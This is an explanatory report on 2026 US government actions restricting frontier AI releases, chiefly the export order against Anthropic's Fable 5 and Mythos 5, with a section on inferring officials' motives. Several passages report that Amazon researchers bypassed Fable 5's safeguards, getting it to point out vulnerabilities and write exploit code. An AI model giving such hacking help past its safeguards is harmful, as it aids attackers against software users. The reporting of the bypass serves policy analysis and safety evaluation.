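# Why governments act against frontier AI releases: security, lobbying and regulatory capture compared

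## What governments have done, and with what powers

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead in 2026. It also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as frontier developers.

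Until 2026, American AI companies largely decided when to release a model and who could use it. That year, the US government asked OpenAI to hold back a model, required Anthropic to get export licences for two others, and tried to exclude Anthropic from military contracts. These are release restrictions, meaning government acts that stop, delay or narrow access to a model, whether by binding order, request or exclusion from contracts. This section describes American powers because the leading developers are American.

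### Why software flaws drew in security officials

The Trump administration took office opposed to AI regulation and revoked the Biden-era executive order on AI on its first day. Mondaq, which carries law firms' briefings, attributes the administration's later change in policy to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

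Most large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider break in. If the software's maker does not know about such a flaw (a "zero-day"), there is no patch for it. A model that finds zero-days can help the maker fix them or help an attacker write code to exploit them. So a government worried about attacks has some reason to care who gets the model first, even if everybody gets it eventually.

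Anthropic itself raised the alarm in April 2026, when it announced Mythos and warned that malicious hackers could turn the model's skill at finding flaws into a weapon. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington. But Sacks also said there was "some truth to it", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). That concession is more credible because he was blaming Anthropic for the scrutiny.

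### The agencies

The Commerce Department controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues licences. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models. The Pentagon, which the administration and recent official texts call the Department of War, buys AI for the armed forces and can exclude suppliers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking and electronic intelligence agency, assesses how well models can hack.

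The White House coordinates all this. On July 18, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Informal requests

The weakest measure is a request, which any official can make without a statute or a published reason. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers at the administration's request. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were now choosing company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Axios newsletter *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

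A company can legally refuse a government request, but whether it can do so in practice depends on what the government might do next. The Center for American Progress argues that after the export order against Anthropic two weeks earlier, every developer had to read a request as a threat. That is an inference about what OpenAI's managers were thinking. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards a broader one and said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

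### Voluntary review before release

The next stronger measure is an agreement in which a developer lets the government examine a model before customers get it. CAISI was already doing this before the June order. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Under these agreements, developers may hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

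The executive order of June 2 added a second channel. Trump had declined to sign an earlier version on May 21, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, as PBS reported. The version he signed, Executive Order 14409, appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defence, with Trump telling agencies to harden their own networks and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate how they find flaws and distribute patches.

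Section 3 of the order covers new models. Under section 3(a), officials develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director and others. The order does not name CAISI, and Commerce has only a consultative role, through the director of NIST.

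Under section 3(b), the same officials design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development counts as covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to pick the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

Under the order, the government's window of up to 30 days comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". News reports, including AsiaOne's, usually describe it as a review before *public* release, which comes later if the developer stages its release. If a developer gives partners the model in March and the public in May, the government's window falls in February. The order contains no step at which an official approves or refuses a release.

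Section 3(c) goes further, providing that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress finds a "stark contradiction" between this and the export order that Commerce issued ten days later. On the text alone, the contradiction is weaker than it looks, because section 3(c) governs only how to read section 3, section 5 preserves any authority that departments already hold by law, and Commerce cited existing export powers for its own order. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court. The word "voluntary" therefore describes the review and does not protect a developer against the other measures.

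The resulting framework is not public. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) cites a White House official who said it was complete by the August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Most public information about its contents comes from unnamed people briefed on White House meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not publish the underlying files, and only if they combine "state-of-the-art capabilities" with "national security risks". Neither phrase has a clear definition. During the 30-day review, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. Various administration officials take part, and no single agency is in charge.

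CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and Conner (2026) reported the same in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so that article and *The Many Open Questions* give one critic's view. There is an obvious reason to keep the tests secret, since a published benchmark would show an adversary what American officials look for. That reason applies less clearly to the definition of which companies the rules cover.

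### Exclusion from government contracts

The government can also decline to buy a company's products. Its strongest tool for doing so is the supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier's product could be used to subvert government systems. Two statutes authorize this designation, with different safeguards.

The Pentagon's own power comes from section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. Only the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use it, and only for national security systems. It applies only to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The secretary must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must then notify committees of Congress.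 Both the finding and the notice can be classified.

The secretary may also limit disclosure of the basis for the decision after finding that disclosing it would be riskier than not. The statute bars review of actions under that power in a bid protest (a supplier's formal challenge to a contract decision) or in federal court. Until December 2024, the secretary needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Congress replaced this with a lighter duty to consult procurement or other relevant officials.

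Section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code gives a similar power to the head of any executive agency, including the Pentagon. It defines the risk more broadly, referring to "any person" rather than "an adversary", but gives the supplier more chance to object. The supplier gets notice, an account of the reasons so far as national security allows, and 30 days to respond. In an urgent case, the agency can act before giving notice. Again, the reasons go to the supplier and to Congress, and nobody has to publish them.

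Both statutes cover what the government and its contractors buy for government work, not a supplier's ordinary sales to private customers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began in February 2026, is about a designation of this kind.

### Export licences

Export law also covers private customers, but only foreign ones. The US Commerce Department normally publishes a list of controlled items, and companies check it and apply to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence before sending a listed item abroad.

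BIS can act more quickly by notifying a company directly, without publishing a rule. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets it tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for particular exports, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an is-informed letter. Licence applications then face a presumption of denial.

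US export law also covers some disclosures made inside the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States makes a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer from India works in San Francisco on a temporary visa, a colleague who shows the engineer controlled technology has exported it to India. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status. A licence requirement can therefore apply to technology that an AI developer shares with its own research staff.

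Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It is open to dispute whether the power extends that far, because customers rarely receive a copy of a closed model. They send text to the developer's computers and get text back. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it.

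Commerce does not have to publish its reasons. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls exempts these functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies invite public comment on rules and lets courts review their decisions. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, said a similar exemption in an earlier export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". That may overstate the position today. One of Anthropic's customers has sued over the June letter, arguing among other things that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority, and that claim does not depend on the quality of the published reasons. Commerce could also choose to act openly. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could publish a control in a holding category of its list (0Y521), which would show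 every developer where the threshold lies.

### Outright bans

The strongest measure would be an order forbidding release to anyone. The Center for American Progress says Congress has not explicitly authorised the control that the administration already exercises. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, wrote of the June 2 order that a mandatory licence or preclearance scheme would need an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt without one. A new statute would also determine how much the government had to disclose. The Center wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

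A measure narrower than a ban can still have the same effect. After the June 12 letter, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, it said, it could not block only foreign users at short notice.

### The decisions in order of date

| Date (2026) | Decision | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From February | Pentagon seeks to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk | Contract exclusion | Center for American Progress |
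| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review | Federal Register |
| June 12 | Commerce requires licences for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export licence | Mayer Brown |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Export licence, eased | Mayer Brown |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 customers at the administration's request | Informal request | AsiaOne |
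| July 8 (reported) | Administration clears GPT-5.6 for broad launch | Informal request, lifted | Center for American Progress |
| Early August | White House completes its framework and keeps it private | Voluntary review | Axios |

Congress granted the binding powers to protect national security, so the reason behind each decision matters. A restriction that is justified as a defence against attack may be an abuse if officials imposed it to help a developer's rival or punish a critic.

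## How to tell one motive from another

People who argue about a release restriction often agree on what the government did but disagree about why. They usually attribute it to security, lobbying, regulatory capture or retaliation. Each explanation is easy to defend when it is vague, so it helps to state each one in a form that evidence could prove wrong.

### What each explanation predicts

Under the security explanation, the government acted because it believed the release endangered national security. This explanation can be true even if officials misjudged the danger. It would be false if they did not take the danger seriously, for example if they knowingly left equally dangerous models alone.

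On the lobbying explanation, the government acted because a company with an interest in the outcome asked it to or supplied the case for acting. This would be false if no such company reached officials before they decided. The definition is broad enough to include a company that reports a real flaw in another company's product, even if officials would have done the same on hearing it from a university.

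The regulatory capture explanation is that the government acted because its policy has come to serve the interests of the industry, or of some firms in it, over the public's. Theories differ on how this happens, but all describe a pattern, so a single decision cannot establish capture. The explanation would be false if, over many decisions, the costs and benefits did not match the interests of the supposedly favoured firms.

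The retaliation explanation is that the government acted to punish a company for its speech, politics or refusal to comply. This would be false if the people who made the decision did not know about the speech or refusal, or would have treated a friendly company the same way. Courts have their own test for retaliation.

| | Security | Lobbying | Regulatory capture | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
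| Timing | Soon after officials learn of a danger | Soon after an interested company contacts officials | No single trigger; similar decisions recur over years | Soon after the company criticises or defies officials |
| Target | Any model with the dangerous ability | A company whose loss helps the one that made contact | Firms outside the favoured group | The critic, even where its products are no more dangerous than others |
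| Breadth of the measure | About as wide as the danger | Wide enough to cost the target business | Burdens that favoured firms can carry and others cannot | Wider than the danger requires |
| Treatment of comparators | Similar models get similar treatment | The lobbying company's own models escape | Favoured firms' models escape, whoever complained | Models from uncritical companies escape |
| Reasons given | Specific, technical and stable over time | Close to the company's own submission | The industry's general arguments | Shifting, or concerned with the company's attitude |
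| Conditions for lifting it | Someone fixes the danger or shows it to be small | The lobbying company gets what it wanted | The measure starts to hurt favoured firms | The company apologises, concedes or changes its politics |

The conditions for lifting a measure distinguish the motives better than its timing or breadth. A software fix should satisfy officials who fear an attack but not officials who want an apology. Timing is weak evidence when officials learn of a danger from a company with a stake in the outcome, because the security and lobbying explanations then predict the same date. Breadth is also weak evidence, because frightened officials in a hurry may choose a broader measure than they need.

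How officials treat similar models or developers is probably the best test of the security explanation. The other three explanations all predict uneven treatment, so finding it does not show which of them is right. The models or developers being compared must also be similar in the respect officials cared about. After the June export order, Anthropic argued that less capable models could do the same things the White House was complaining about, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If officials knew this was true, the order is hard to explain by security alone. But if they had reason to think Anthropic's models would help an attacker more, the other models were not a fair comparison.

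### Process tracing

Only a handful of release restrictions exist, and they differ in almost every respect, so it is hard to find their causes by comparing them. Process tracing can test causes within a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, which the investigator selects and analyses in the light of particular hypotheses. In practice, the investigator reconstructs the sequence of events and asks what should have happened at each step if a given explanation were true.

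Collier uses the term "hoop test" for a check on evidence that an explanation needs in order to stay under consideration. For lobbying to explain the June 12 export order against Anthropic, an interested company must have reached officials before they decided. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. Jassy told him that Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Anthropic's Fable 5 model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. The lobbying explanation therefore passes the test, but this adds little support, since a public-spirited warning would have reached Bessent in the same way.

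A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would nearly prove an explanation but whose absence barely weakens it. For retaliation, one example would be a message in which the deciding official ordered a restriction because the company had criticised the president. Few officials would write such a message, so its absence does little to rule out retaliation.

Collier's scheme has two other tests. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, which is rare in social science. A straw-in-the-wind test only makes an explanation somewhat more or less plausible. Collier illustrates it with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dead horse trainer is found with a bill for an expensive dress that his wife knows nothing about. The bill suggests another woman and money trouble, and therefore a motive for fixing a race, but it proves none of this. Most public evidence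 about motives in Washington is of this kind. Several such clues can add up to a good case if they are independent of each other.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Collier warns against taking the boundaries between these tests rigidly. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the categories altogether, on the grounds that evidence always confirms by degrees. They use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that sets how far new evidence should change a belief. Its odds form compares two explanations directly:

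P(A | E) / P(B | E) = ( P(A) / P(B) ) × ( P(E | A) / P(E | B) )

A and B are the rival explanations and E is the evidence. P(A) is the probability of A before one sees the evidence, and P(A | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | A) is the probability of the evidence if A is true. The likelihood ratio, P(E | A) / P(E | B), is how many times as probable the evidence is if A is true as it is if B is true. The odds of A against B after one sees the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

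Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it is. Fairfield and Charman discuss a textbook "smoking gun" that has a probability of 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false. The ratio is 4, which turns even odds into 4 to 1. That is helpful but far from proof, and they suggest reserving "decisive" for ratios of about 1,000.

To estimate a likelihood ratio, one asks how likely the evidence would be if the first explanation were true, then how likely it would be if the second were. People tend to skip the second question. Someone who suspects retaliation may cite the administration's existing anger at Anthropic and the harshness of the order, which both fit retaliation, without considering that honestly alarmed officials might have issued much the same order.

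The rival explanation also has to be specific. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. "It wasn't really about security" is too vague to test because it covers lobbying, capture, retaliation and confusion, each of which makes different evidence likely.

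Fairfield and Charman admit that putting numbers on this involves a good deal of guesswork. The starting odds are a particular problem, since a reader who distrusts the Trump administration will choose different ones from a reader who distrusts Anthropic. One of their remedies is to report likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds. The two readers may still reach different conclusions, but they can agree on which motive a piece of evidence favors. They can also tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about what they believed beforehand.

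### Trigger, receptiveness and but-for cause

"Why did the government do it?" contains at least three questions. The first is what triggered the decision, meaning the event that made officials act on that day. The second is why officials were inclined to respond to the event as they did. The third is whether they would have made the same decision without a particular factor. If they would not have, that factor is a but-for cause.

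The June export order shows how far the answers can diverge. In Nolan's account, the trigger was Jassy's call to Bessent about a safeguard bypass. Nolan also says officials were already receptive, because the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic had deepened the hostility of those who worked on technology policy, and the security agencies had grown uneasy as Anthropic gave more companies access to Mythos. Bessent was already worried about the damage that AI-powered attacks could do to the financial system, which was largely why he was leading the administration's response to Mythos.

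It is still unclear whether the order would have come without the call. According to the White House, the administration had first threatened Anthropic with export controls about two weeks earlier. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the threat followed news that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos. If that is accurate, Jassy's call may explain when the order came and perhaps why it covered Fable, but not why officials turned to export controls. However, officials do not carry out every threat, and they made this one over access to Mythos, before Fable was on the market. The White House also has an interest in showing that its concerns predated Amazon's complaint.

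The same question applies to the factors that made officials receptive. To judge whether the Pentagon dispute was a but-for cause, we would need to know how officials would have responded to the same bypass in a model from a company they liked. Nobody can observe that directly, so how officials treated other developers is important evidence.

### Why several explanations can be true together

Bayes' rule in this form compares explanations that exclude each other, but motives rarely do. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science. Two causes may contribute to the same result independently or produce it jointly. Officials could have feared the safeguard bypass, learned of it from a company with its own interests, and trusted Anthropic's assurances less because they disliked Anthropic. Security, lobbying and retaliation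 would then each be part of the explanation.

Fairfield and Charman treat each mixture of motives as a separate hypothesis. With two possible motives, they distinguish five hypotheses: almost entirely the first, mostly the first, roughly equal, mostly the second, and almost entirely the second. These exclude each other, so Bayes' rule applies again. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that it is difficult to say exactly what "mostly" means.

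The but-for question separates the possibilities more sharply. Suppose officials both feared the bypass and resented Anthropic. If only the fear would have been enough to produce the order, the security explanation is correct, and the resentment was real but made no difference. If only the resentment would have been enough, the retaliation explanation is correct. If either would have been enough on its own, neither was a but-for cause, although both were real motives.

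The hardest case is the one in which officials would not have acted without both the security fear and their poor relations with Anthropic. A friendlier company with the same flaw would then have escaped, so Anthropic would have a real grievance about unequal treatment. But the security reason would not be a pretext, because a pretext is a stated reason that officials did not act on, and here they acted partly out of fear. In much of the public argument, people assume that the danger was either genuine or an excuse, which leaves this case out.

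### Common errors

**Inferring motive from who gained.** An order that takes a company's best models off the market is likely to send some customers to its competitors. That happens whether officials acted out of fear, as a favour or from spite, so the gain has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Carpenter (2004) examines a related problem in *Protection without Capture*, which models an agency that approves products, such as drugs, and that learns as it goes and responds to political pressure. Carpenter asks whether large firms might enjoy protection even when they have not captured the agency. They might, because an agency that has already examined ten products from a large firm knows more about that firm than about a newcomer, and may approve the eleventh sooner for that reason alone.

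It is unclear who gained from the June order. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's valuation, like Anthropic's, depends on customers around the world adopting its most advanced models, so a precedent for restricting them could hurt both companies. Amazon, which raised the alarm, is one of Anthropic's largest investors. A gain is better evidence of motive when it depends on a detail that the security reason does not require, such as an exemption that fits only the company that asked for the measure.

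**Treating a government as one mind.** *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) argued that analysts habitually explain a government's acts as the choices of a single rational person, when the real decision-maker is "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors". On October 4, 1962, American officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where they suspected the Soviet Union was installing missiles. The successful flight came ten days later. Allison found that the State Department had spent part of that time pressing for less risky options, while the Air Force and the CIA fought over whose pilots should fly. Someone who pictured the government as one person would instead look for its reason for waiting.

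Allison's model of bureaucratic politics treats decisions as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, information and aims. Sometimes one group wins, but more often the result is "distinct from what anyone intended". On this view, an investigator should ask who took part in a decision and what each of them knew and wanted. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were among those who met on June 12 to discuss Fable. None of the three runs the Pentagon, so anyone who thinks the order was revenge for the contract dispute has to show how the Pentagon's grievance reached the people who decided, or that those people had grievances of their own.

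Bargaining and routine can also make a measure look more deliberate than it was. Hostile officials might have wanted the June order to cover Anthropic's own foreign staff and force a complete shutdown. But the deemed-export rule covers foreign staff anyway, so the order could also have been broad because Commerce used a legal tool it already had.

Official silence doesn't prove either a good motive or a bad one. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that Commerce lifted the controls without ever having explained them. Officials would keep quiet whether they were protecting a real secret or had something to hide, and silence is also normal because Commerce does not have to publish reasons for its export decisions. Critics therefore go too far if they take the silence as a sign that there was no good reason, as do supporters if they take it as a sign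 of secret intelligence.

Silence is informative when it departs from someone's usual behaviour. In "Silver Blaze", the guard dog's silence on the night the horse disappeared is a clue only because the dog would have barked at a stranger. Even so, Collier classes it as a "straw in the wind", meaning weak evidence that cannot settle the question by itself. The equivalent in Washington would be an agency that normally briefs a company in confidence but refused this time, or one that would not show its evidence even to a judge in a closed hearing.

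Fairfield and Charman suggest treating similar stories from similar sources as a single piece of evidence. Cai and Haslett's account of the order, published by Politico, relied on two administration officials and a senior White House official, all anonymous. Fortune (2026) and IAPP then repeated Politico's report that the export controls were a "last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic. All three versions come from the same reporting. Once we have the first article, the other two are about equally likely under any explanation of the order, so they do little to show which explanation is right. The suggestion would apply even to the three officials, who belonged to one administration and had the same decision to defend.

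It also helps to record the evidence as "this source stated X" rather than as X. Fortune reports that David Sacks, the president's adviser, rejected any connection between the order and the Pentagon dispute. Sacks would very probably have denied a connection even if there was one, so his denial is very weak evidence against it.

The same caution applies to a second reason for the order. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported on June 13 that, according to one unnamed person, the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Two days later, Axios attributed a similar concern to the White House. The two reports support each other to some degree if Albergotti's source worked outside the White House, but otherwise they repeat one claim from one interested party. Readers cannot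 tell where the source worked, so the second report should count as less than full confirmation.

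## The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, step by step

The best evidence about the June export order is in writing. Reporters saw all three letters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic, on June 12, 26 and 30, and Anthropic published two statements. Accounts of the phone calls that led to the first letter are much less certain, because they come mostly from unnamed people on one side or the other.

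### Before the launch

Since April, Anthropic had offered an earlier Mythos model only through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use it to find and patch flaws in their own software. Amazon was one of the 12 launch partners. According to Nolan, who cites the Washington Post, the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. SK Telecom, which some outlets identified as the company, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

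*Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls at that point but held off once Anthropic had cut off the company's access. Nolan, also citing the Post, adds that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relies on the same Post reporting, so it is not a second source. But a source close to Anthropic confirmed to Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company and that Anthropic had complied.

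### June 9: Anthropic releases both models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for hacking help.

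It is unclear how far the government had agreed to the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, among others, to test the safeguards beforehand. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government did not object. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. All three claims come from Anthropic's side. The executive order of June 2 contained no approval step, so "approval" may have meant only that nobody objected.

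### June 11: Amazon raises the alarm

Amazon's researchers used their bypass to get Fable to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30, Anthropic acknowledged the exploit code and added that every other model it tested could produce the same code.

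Two people familiar with Amazon gave Nolan the fullest account of how this reached the government. They said Amazon told Anthropic first. Jassy then mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call scheduled for another purpose, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent. When he did, he also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all developers' frontier models.

In this version, the warning was almost accidental. Axios' sources made it sound more deliberate. They said Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the bypass. Both versions could be true if Jassy spoke to Bessent during the day and Amazon followed up in the evening.

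Several outlets, citing their own unnamed sources, reported that Amazon alerted the government, so the claim is fairly well supported. Anthropic later wrote that the order came after the government became aware of a report by Amazon researchers, but did not say who had passed it on. Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied the call. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

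### The other companies and the NSA

Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and that these calls helped bring about the shutdown. It did not name the companies or report what they said. The nearest thing to confirmation is The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), which cites a single Reuters source describing Jassy as "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns that week. This implies that at least one other company was involved, but does not confirm that there were five.

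Officials then asked the NSA to help review the problem, according to a Wired report, *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable's guardrails. If the report is right, officials had a technical opinion from inside the government before they acted, though the NSA had at most about a day to form it. Wired's sources were unnamed, and their summary doesn't make clear whether the NSA meant all of the guardrails or only the part that Amazon had bypassed.

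### June 12: the deadline, the letter and the shutdown

The two sides disagree about when Friday's talks began. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1pm giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", without further details. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had not previously indicated it saw Fable as such a threat. These accounts can all be true only if the morning's talks were about the bypass and officials did not yet call it a national security matter.

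The deadline would have expired at 2:30pm, but Commerce did not act until nearly three hours later. Calls continued in the meantime. Lutnick spoke to Amodei while Commerce was drafting the letter, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*.

Anthropic says it received the letter at 5:21pm Eastern time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent it. Lutnick told Amodei that, until further notice, Anthropic would need a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the passage. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

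News agencies that saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, said he had cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both descriptions could be accurate if Lutnick named a kind of risk the export rules cover but gave no facts to show that these models created it. The link between the letter and Amazon's bypass comes from Anthropic's understanding of events and from officials' later statements.

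Amazon's finding concerned Fable's safeguards, but Lutnick's letter also restricted Mythos 5, which Amazon had not tested and only selected partners could use. The letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company took both models offline for everyone by about 10pm.

### The rival accounts

Sacks gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration issued the controls "reluctantly". Anthropic had called the order a misunderstanding in its June 12 statement.

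| Point | Anthropic's side | The administration's side |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given | 90 minutes, starting with a call at 1pm (unnamed source) | Hours of talks from early Friday (unnamed official) |
| What officials asked for | Take down both models (unnamed source) | Fix the bypass or withdraw Fable (Sacks) |
| Evidence | A verbal account from the government, and no specifics in the letter (company statement) | A bypass found by a partner that both sides trusted (Sacks) |
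| Seriousness | A narrow bypass that exposed nothing other models could not find (company statement) | A way to strip away Fable's guardrails (unnamed people, describing the NSA's view) |
| Why the order came | A misunderstanding (company statement) | A last resort after Amodei refused (Sacks and unnamed officials) |

Other officials blamed Anthropic's response. A senior official said that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision (summarised in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White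 House to shut down*).

The accounts overlap more than the table suggests. Both sides say Amodei argued the bypass was narrow, and Anthropic kept Fable online until the letter arrived. The claim that he would not withdraw the model voluntarily is therefore well supported.

The claim that Amodei refused to *fix* it is harder to assess. Anthropic's eventual fix, announced 18 days later, was a newly trained classifier. If the 90-minute deadline is accurate, the company could hardly have built one in time, so its realistic options that afternoon were to withdraw Fable or promise a fix. No published account quotes Amodei's reply, so it is unclear whether he rejected a fix altogether or only the demand to take the model down first.

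Anthropic probably knew what Amazon had found, although it complained that it got no specifics. In the same statement, the company said it had seen a demonstration of the technique and had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It shared Amazon's report with an outside expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. Anthropic had not received the government's own explanation of why the finding justified an export order.

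### June 13 to 25: negotiations

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. They met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them, according to a Reuters source. The day before, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Nolan. Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging the danger of any future bypass.

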